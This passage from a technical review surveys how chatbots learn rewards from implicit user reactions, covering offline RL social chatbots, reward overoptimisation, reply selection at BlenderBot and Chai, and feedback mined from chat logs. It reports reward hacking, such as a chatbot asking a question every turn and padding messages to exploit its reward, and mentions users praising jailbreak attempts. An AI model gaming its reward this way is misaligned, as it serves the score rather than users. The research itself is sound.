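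Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the three explanations in the table are about as simple as any that fit, while a realistic account of human biases is probably more complicated. Reversing both the planner and the reward also produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.

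Inference from logs can still work despite the proof. People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that an algorithm needs such assumptions too. ISO makes one such assumption, that users are approximately rational, which rules out a user who hates rephrasing but does it anyway. The assumption works in the simulations because the researchers built most of the simulated users to fit it.

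Ratings also have to be interpreted, because clicking 5 is a behaviour too, and we can only assume it means the user is satisfied. That assumption is usually safer than taking a sixth attempt at the same request as a sign of satisfaction.

Newer models of users separate what people do from what they think of a reply. Naous and colleagues trained simulated users on ChatGPT logs to produce a private rating from 1 to 5 before each new message. The logs contained no ratings, so Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. The simulated users therefore learned Gemini's assumptions about what a rephrased request means.

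## Social chatbots retrained on how users reacted

ISO infers what users value from everything they do. A simpler way to learn from a log without ratings is to decide in advance which reactions are good signs, such as a laugh or a long answer, and reward the replies that prompted them. GELI did this with happy faces. Every reply then gets its own score, so there is no need to divide a rating among the turns. But the result depends on which reactions are chosen. People use social chatbots for company or entertainment, so there is no completed task, such as a booking, to check the result against.

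### Turning reactions into rewards

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They scored each reply on seven signals and added the scores with roughly equal weights.

| Signal | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
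| Sentiment | A model trained to predict emojis in tweets scores the user's next message |
| Improving sentiment | The conversation's most positive moment comes after its most negative one |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" appears in the user's answer |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's answer |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, shared out among the replies |
| Similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the reply |
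| Questions | 0.5 for a question word and 0.5 for a question mark |

The score for conversation length gives reply $n$ in a conversation of $N$ turns a value of $\gamma^{N-n}N$, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. This is odd because the replies closest to the end get the highest values, although the user left soon after them.

A second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), collected about 45,000 pairs and compared 30 candidate signals with users' upvotes and downvotes. The researchers kept eight that matched the votes, including sentiment, laughter and two new signals that reward the chatbot for not repeating itself. They left out conversation length because it was no higher for upvoted replies. Four of the eight signals depend only on the chatbot's words, so the chatbot can raise them without satisfying users.

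### Why a fixed log leads to overvalued replies

Both studies trained the chatbots on the log alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on such methods, explains that learning from live conversations is tedious because an untrained agent produces mostly nonsense. A fixed log also lets researchers test the new chatbot before anyone else uses it.

The training method was Q-learning, which estimates the value $Q$ of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

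$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

In these studies an action is a single word from a vocabulary of 20,000, but the problem is easier to see with whole replies. In an invented example, a chatbot can give five replies, each with a true value of 1. Only reply A appears in the log, so the network has to estimate the other four values without data on them.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
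|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The guesses are right on average, but taking the maximum tends to select one that is too high by chance. The agent will always choose E and expect 1.8 from it.

The error also spreads to earlier turns, since their values include the value of the best next reply. With a discount factor of 0.5, which Jaques and colleagues used, the value of the reply before E is 0.4 too high. If the maximum adds a new error of 0.8 at every turn, the total error approaches 0.8 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would approach 8.

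An agent that talks to live users corrects such overestimates by acting on them. It tries E, receives 1 and lowers its estimate. An agent trained only on the log can't try E, so its estimate stays too high.

One remedy is to use more cautious estimates. Jaques and colleagues ran the network five times with random parts switched off and took the lowest result. If the five estimates for A are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, its value becomes 0.9. If the estimates for E are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.1, its value drops from an average of 1.8 to 0.6, and the agent prefers A. This works only when the network's estimates vary more for unfamiliar replies than for familiar ones.

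### How the KL penalty works

The other remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the agent close to the original language model $\pi_0$. For a single choice, the agent maximises

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

where a larger $c$ gives the penalty more influence. The best policy multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows with the estimated value, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

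$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(Q(s,a)/c\big)$$

Suppose the original model gives only A or E, and gives E 1% of the time. The estimated value of E is still 1.8, compared with 1.0 for A. The table shows how often the retrained agent gives E.

| Penalty | Chance of reply E | KL distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| $c = 2$ | 1.5% | 0.001 |
| $c = 0.1$ | 97% | 4.3 |
| None | 100% | 4.6 |

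Both studies set $c = 2$, which keeps the overvalued reply rare. But the penalty doesn't correct the estimate, and it would suppress E just as much if E really were worth 1.8.

Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty word by word. They gave the chatbot one bonus for choosing words that were likely under the original model and another for keeping its choices varied. The second bonus discourages it from settling on a few stock phrases.

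### Warmer reactions but lower ratings

Paid workers then chatted with the new chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so totals could range from 5 to 35. The table shows the 2020 results. The totals have margins of error of about 1 to 2 points. "Users' reactions" combines signals from the users' messages and is measured in standard deviations from the average. The last column repeats the comparison with a better original model.

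| Chatbot | Total rating | Users' reactions | Total rating, better original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | −0.04 | 18.6 |
| No penalty | 8.7 | 0.01 | 11.9 |
| No penalty, cautious estimates | 9.4 | −0.12 | 11.1 |
| KL penalty | 12.2 | 0.10 | 14.0 |
| KL penalty, softer maximum | 11.3 | 0.25 | 14.7 |

Cautious estimates alone made little difference. The KL penalty helped considerably, but recovered less than half of the loss. Without the penalty, the chatbot exploited the reward for questions by asking one every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and filled every message to the maximum length.

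The penalised chatbots drew warmer reactions than the original but received lower ratings. Users' politeness may explain part of this. In one conversation from 2019, a user wrote "hey, what's up?" and the chatbot answered that it was happy the user was not alone. The answer barely made sense, but the user thanked the chatbot for being nice, which counts as a success when reactions are scored by sentiment.

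Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log made the chatbots repeat a narrow range of well-received phrases. The ratings fit this explanation, since diversity fell more than any other quality. When they trained chatbots on one signal at a time, the one rewarded for avoiding repetition did best, with a total of 15.5. None of the single-signal chatbots beat the original, so the problem was not just that the signals were weighted badly.

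### Reward overoptimisation

Errors also appear when an agent can get a score for any reply it produces, because the scoring model only estimates quality. As training raises the estimated reward, true quality often rises at first and then falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation without the expense of human ratings. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

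They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the chatbot writes $n$ candidate replies and sends the one with the highest estimated reward. The KL distance of best-of-$n$ from the original chatbot is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance, the true scores closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

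Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ gives the following true scores:

| Candidates | KL distance | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the pattern to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the reward model, which makes some of the apparent gain illusory. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, half of the gain in estimated reward is real. Noise slows the improvement but cannot reverse it. The second kind, which is the main cause of the fall, occurs on replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the model may keep scoring them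 higher after the extra length stops helping.

A KL penalty did not solve this problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given distance from the original model, agents trained with the penalty had no better true scores than agents trained without it. The penalty only made them stop closer to the original model, though the team warns that this result may depend on the training settings. This is compatible with the large benefit that Jaques and colleagues found, because their unpenalised chatbots had drifted far past the point where stopping would have helped.

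Fresh feedback also helps. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the true score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

The problem persists in current systems. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using a small AI judge to score its answers against a checklist. During training, this judge and a stronger one also scored answers to a separate set of questions. The small judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and fell to about 28% by step 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random part of the checklist at each training step reduced the decline but did not stop it. The stronger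 judge is not a person, so these figures do not measure how much worse the answers became for users.

How far an agent can safely go depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons between replies in the training data and $K$ is the KL distance. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, moving further away brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times the data allows about twice the distance and, by this formula, 40% more gain. The experiments used a large reward model in place of people, as in the 2022 study.

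A fall is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks replies perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring reply does no harm. Overoptimisation happens only when the errors favour some kinds of replies over others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve even in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

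### Choosing among 20 BlenderBot replies

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several signals on a much larger log of 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public Meta chatbot, and the users' answers to them.

For each signal, the researchers labelled a reply 1 if the user reacted in the desired way and 0 otherwise. They trained a classifier to predict this label from the conversation so far and the reply. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidates for each new reply, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the reaction. This method leaves BlenderBot unchanged and selects only from replies it could already have given, so BlenderBot cannot drift into gibberish as the unpenalised Q-learning chatbots did.

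Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. For answers of 20 words or more, for example, the chosen reply won 43% and lost 31%, with the rest tied. An AI model classified the replies' behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Reaction that the classifier predicts | Preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
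|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive or neutral answer, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive answer, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful answer, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

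Choosing replies that were likely to get any answer did not improve the chatbot's replies, and more of them were controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may provoke users into responding once more. The classifier also had little basis for choosing between replies. It already gave BlenderBot's usual replies an average score of 0.957 for getting an answer, so most candidates probably scored almost the same.

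Long answers were a more useful signal. Someone who writes 20 words is usually interested but may also be arguing, which could explain the higher share of unfriendly replies. That increase could also be chance. The percentages appear to come from 200 replies per signal, so the rise from 9% to 12.5% would be only seven replies. The fall in controversial replies with the joy signal, from 34 to 17 out of 200, is less likely to be chance.

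The joy signal has a different weakness. Pang and colleagues caution that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice or everyday misfortunes. If a user writes that their dog has died, a good reply may well draw a sad answer, while a cheerful change of subject is more likely to draw a joyful one. A classifier trained on joy would favour the change of subject. The crowd workers might not have objected, because their instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly.

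Removing the off-topic, controversial, unfriendly and insincere replies raised the preference scores to 15.9 for long answers and 16.8 for joy. A company could therefore combine a reaction signal with a separate filter for bad behaviour.

Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages, or how many more words, a user would send after a reply. The classifiers were less than 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so the researchers dropped both signals. A single reply apparently has little predictable effect on how long a conversation lasts, which is a problem for methods that try to attribute a conversation's length to individual replies.

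The crowd workers only read the replies. Nobody tested whether the replies led users to give longer or more joyful answers, which would require live users.

### Conversation length and retention at Chai

Chai runs an app where people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues explicitly aimed to make Chai's chatbots more engaging. They assumed that users who enjoy the replies talk for longer and come back more often.

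The method resembles the one for BlenderBot but uses four candidates per reply instead of 20. One classifier predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to regenerate it. A third predicted both together. Irvine and colleagues assigned a separate group of new users to each classifier and to the unmodified chatbot, and followed them for 30 days. Retention is the share of users still chatting on day 30. All changes in the table are relative to the unmodified chatbot.

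| The classifier predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The classifier that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Another hardly lengthened them but improved retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the 12.6-point gap between these two is probably real. An agent trained only for longer conversations would have missed most of the available gain in retention.

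Regenerating a reply is also a clearer signal than leaving, which can have many causes. A user who presses the regenerate button has rejected one reply and wants to go on talking. Each press is therefore close to a turn-level label, although some people probably press the button out of curiosity.

Conversation length also depends on factors other than the wording of replies, such as reply speed. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

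Users' ratings were only loosely related to conversation length. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. Choosing replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, while choosing replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more for length than finding excellent ones, though with so many four-star ratings, the classifier may have had trouble telling good replies from excellent ones.

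Retention is better evidence of satisfaction than conversation length. Users have to choose to come back weeks later, and those who find the chatbot unpleasant can easily stay away. Because the study compared separate groups of new users over the same period, the change in replies is the most likely cause of the higher retention.

But people can also come back out of loneliness or habit, and retention doesn't show why the others left. If 10 out of 100 users would normally remain after a month, a 30% improvement means that 13 do, and the opinions of the other 87 are still unknown.

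Irvine and colleagues report how their classifiers affected conversation length, regenerated replies and retention, but not star ratings. They could have asked random samples of both groups, including people who had stopped using the app, how satisfied they were and whether they wished they had spent less time on it.

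## Assistant chat logs and users' follow-up messages

People who use a general assistant such as ChatGPT often reveal what they thought of a reply in their next message. They may rephrase the request, correct a mistake or complain if the answer was poor, and say thanks, move on to another task or leave if it was good. A correction is more informative than a laugh or a long answer, because it also shows what the assistant should have done.

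Researchers mostly study users' follow-up messages in two public collections. WildChat contains logs from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare anonymous models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) quotes one message from these logs: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". The assistant had presumably stopped partway through a long list of instructions.

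The message contains both praise and a complaint. Training on the praise would lead an assistant to produce more unfinished replies like this one, while training on the complaint would teach it to finish its lists. Liu and colleagues gave each message a single label, under a rule that praise and criticism never occur together. This message contradicts that rule, but only 5 of the 443 messages they annotated fitted more than one category.

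### How much feedback the logs contain

Estimates of how often users' follow-up messages contain feedback vary widely, even for the same collection of conversations. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to check 148,715 WildChat conversations for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as gratitude or a request for revision, and found at least one in about 6% of messages. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages as negative (17%), positive (1%) or neutral (82%). Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted every rephrasing and request for missing information as negative feedback, which probably explains much of the difference.

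Automatic classifiers also make many errors. When Liu and colleagues used the small model GPT-4o-mini to label the conversations they had annotated, it detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

All three studies found far more criticism than praise. Shi and colleagues warn that data built from such messages therefore overrepresents dissatisfied users.

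### From follow-ups to preference pairs and reward models

Shi and colleagues turned complaints into pairs of replies, with the reply that drew the complaint as the worse one. To get the better one, they had GPT-4 summarise what the user wanted, such as a shorter answer, and then write a new reply with that summary as an instruction. Because some users want harmful content, the instruction also said that the response should be safe.

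This produced 20,281 pairs, each with a better and a worse reply. Shi and colleagues trained small models to imitate the better replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the win rate of Microsoft's Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%.

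Most of this gain probably came from imitating GPT-4 rather than from user feedback. Phi 3 reached 32.5% when trained on GPT-4's replies to ready-made prompts, without any user feedback. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher when trained on pairs without user feedback (40.6%) than on pairs with it (39.4%). User feedback had a clearer advantage when Qwen 2 wrote both replies in each pair itself (42.6% with feedback, 38.3% without).

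Peng and colleagues instead trained a reward model. They sorted follow-up messages into five levels and discarded the neutral ones. The remaining levels are rejection (1), correction of an error (2), engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). For each reply, the model estimates the probability that the user's reaction $y$ would be above each level, and adds these up:

$$\hat f(s, a) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

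If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. The method counts relevant follow-up questions as "engagement", so it treats users who ask them as fairly satisfied, although some may have found the answer unclear.

When an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request, the user often complains, and the classifier labels the reply as bad. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases in a dataset of about 186,000. Correcting so few labels had a surprisingly large effect. The table shows the results without the correction.

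| Test | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model favoured answering almost any request. An assistant trained on it would learn to comply with dangerous requests, because the users who made them were the ones who complained.

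The finished reward model scored 69.7% at choosing a factually correct reply over a more polished wrong one, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight other models. On a more general test, it scored 86.0%, while the best model scored 95.1%. Using the same amount of data from ten times as many users improved the reward model, which suggests that each person's habits matter less when the data comes from more people.

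Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when it generated new replies throughout training for the reward model to score, but only to 58.6 when all the replies came from the original model.

### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use no reward model. An assistant can usually improve its answer after reading the user's complaint, so their method trains it to give the improved answer from the start. The method is a form of self-distillation, which means the assistant learns to imitate a copy of itself. In this case, the copy has already seen the user's next message.

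The training data consist of the dialogue so far $s$, the assistant's reply and the user's next message $o$. The model reads the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates the probability of each token twice. The second time, its prompt also contains the user's next message as a hint. The score for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid s, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})},$$

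where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

In an example from the paper, a user wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the model normally follows "YES" with a comma 60% of the time, but only 5% of the time with the objection in its context. The comma then scores $\ln(0.05/0.60) = -2.5$. If the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 70% to 90%, "YES" scores +0.25. The assistant thus learns to keep "YES" and drop the rest, so the method assigns credit within a reply as well as between replies.

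If the user changes the subject, the hint should make little difference. In the paper's examples, the scores after unrelated messages were close to zero. The method therefore doesn't need a separate classifier to identify which messages contain feedback.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback dataset. They also trained one of these models on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. All scores in the table are percentages.

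| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Following instructions | Hard maths and coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, chats selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, chats selected for feedback | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |

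Most of the changes are small, and some may be due to chance. The smaller model improved most on AlpacaEval 2 but got slightly worse at maths and coding, perhaps because it was worse at inferring what a complaint implied. Copying the logged replies, which came from older OpenAI models, does not explain the gains. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9%.

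The method also adapts a model quickly to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the retrained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed, the model's behaviour reversed too. But the training follows whatever the user asks for, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it does not distinguish reasonable requests from attempts to make the assistant unsafe.

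### When feedback helped and when it hurt

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests whose first reply had drawn a complaint, giving it either the request alone or the request with the first reply and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of new reply. For comparison, they also trained on new replies to random requests.

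The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions with one follow-up each, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
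| Requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Same requests, replies written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training data, replies written using the user's complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench's short questions and the worst on WildBench's complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow their instructions less closely. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again worsened results on WildBench, and it improved MT-Bench results only for Vicuna.

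Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, which makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. It hardly changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score but lowered its WildBench score.

Prompt quality helps explain why praise is unreliable. Liu and colleagues scored prompts with a published rubric and found that those behind praised replies were better than average in WildChat but worse than average in LMSYS. Many of these LMSYS prompts were attempts to make the model break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to go further. An assistant trained to repeat praised replies could therefore learn good habits from WildChat but bad ones from LMSYS.

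Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had two models revise replies that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of cases in which the model fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints, and they show that even a complaint without detail helps, though more detail helps more. The smaller model fixed 49% of these errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it.

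Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the disappointing results of earlier studies on AI judges, which often rate stylistic polish above an actual correction. This could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. In one of their comparisons, a reward model scored the reply written with the complaint higher in only 19% of cases when given just the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint. But GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench and WildBench, so a general bias against feedback cannot explain why training with complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. The judge may have made more mistakes on WildBench's harder questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on feedback, so their study cannot show whether it did.

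### Separating corrections from personal wishes

A clear complaint may not reflect what other users want. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, an assistant that learned from this to make all pasta vegan would annoy most other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI filter to remove such cases before their experiment. The filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

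In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) learn from personal wishes separately instead of discarding them. Their method, SLIFT, uses a language model to split each follow-up message into single points and compare each point with the original request. Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be the set of fully correct answers to request $x$, and $\mathcal{V}(x; c)$ the subset that also satisfies point $c$.

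| Label | Definition | Example after a request for a pasta recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every correct answer satisfies the point: $\mathcal{V}(x; c) = \mathcal{V}(x)$ | "The cooking time is wrong" |
| Spec | Only some correct answers satisfy it | "Make it vegan" |
| Null | The point is vague, unrelated or in conflict with the request | "Now write me a poem" |

In the message about step 17, "Good answer" would probably count as Null and the request to continue as Fix.

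SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the model, one on the Fix points using the hindsight method with a KL penalty, and the other on the Spec points. Given a request and the assistant's draft, the second add-on either approves the draft or suggests a change, which the assistant then makes.

Training on real follow-up messages raised the 14-billion-parameter model Ministral's score by 3.8 percentage points on an instruction-following test and by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, but did not change its performance on knowledge questions. When Li and colleagues used both Fix and Spec points to change the assistant's default behaviour, the instruction-following score fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. When they trained the second add-on without examples of drafts that needed no change, the score fell to 57.6%, about 8 points below the original model. This fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion that a model trained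 to guess at unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

Li and colleagues also tested SLIFT with a language model playing the user, and compared the simulated users' feedback with that of real users. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem and gave the assistant something to act on. The simulated users gave such feedback in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. The gap was almost as large when they matched the kinds of task. Experiments with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how much a company could learn from its own logs.

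### Silence and uneven reactions

All these methods learn from users who reacted, but many satisfied users say nothing. Some kinds of reply also get more reactions than others. A programmer who runs faulty code sees an error message and reports it, while someone who receives a wrong date for a battle may never notice. A reward model trained on complaints could therefore wrongly give the assistant's code lower scores than its history answers.

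Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse simple reactions such as copying a reply. They assume that a user copies a reply only if satisfied with it and also inclined to react. Suppose a factual answer and a comforting reply each go to 100 users. Half of those who like the factual answer copy it into their notes, but few users copy the comforting reply. A company that counts copies could then underestimate how many users liked the comforting reply.

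| | Factual answer | Words of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and copied the reply | 30 | 9 |
| Satisfied but did not copy it | 30 | 81 |
| Dissatisfied | 40 | 10 |

A reward model that treats every reply that users don't copy as a failure would score the factual answer at 30%, although 60% of users were satisfied with it. It would score the comforting reply at 9%, although 90% of users were satisfied with it.

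The correction uses two estimates for each reply, the probability $p$ that a user is satisfied and the probability $e$ that a user is inclined to react. Copied replies count as satisfactory. Among users who did not copy the reply, the share who were satisfied is

$$\frac{p(1 - e)}{1 - pe}.$$

For the factual answer, $p = 0.6$ and $e = 0.5$, so 30 of the 70 silent users (43%) were satisfied. For the words of comfort, $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, so 81 of the 91 silent users (89%) were satisfied. Adding the users who copied the reply gives the correct satisfaction rates of 60% and 90%. In practice, the method starts with rough estimates of $p$ and $e$, uses them to estimate how many silent users were satisfied, updates both estimates, and repeats.

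Wang and colleagues prove that the correction removes the bias if the estimated shares are right. However, the log shows only how often users copied a reply, which is the product of $p$, the share of users who were satisfied, and $e$, the share of satisfied users who copied the reply. A copying rate of 30% fits both $p = 0.6$ with $e = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$ with $e = 0.6$. Starting from the second pair, the formula implies that 20 of the 70 silent users in every 100 were satisfied. Adding the 30 who copied the reply gives 50%, which matches the starting value even if the true share is 60%. Choosing between the pairs requires other information, which could come from regularities across similar replies or from a survey of a random sample of silent users.

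The method also assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to react to the same reply, and that copying a reply always means approval. The second assumption fails when someone copies a wrong answer to show it to a colleague.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on three datasets that already had quality labels, and simulated the copying. Their reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for one that treated silence as disapproval. However, they appear to have hidden positive labels at random, so satisfied users reacted equally often to every kind of reply. The results therefore show that the method can handle silence, but they are weaker evidence that it can handle uneven reactions.

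### Mouse and eye movements

Users who give no feedback still move the mouse and read the screen. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and gaze while paid crowd workers asked AI assistants about topics of their choice. About ten times a second, software used webcam video to estimate where each worker was looking. The final dataset covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers.

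For 695 of the questions, the workers saw two replies side by side and chose the better one. Reward models that used only the text predicted these choices with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised the accuracy to 64%. Mouse data contributed more, especially for long replies, because people have to move the pointer to the text to scroll. Eye movements were more useful for short replies.

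The 64% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the questions they later used for testing. With 695 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.6 points. 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, so the patterns may not hold for a wider public.

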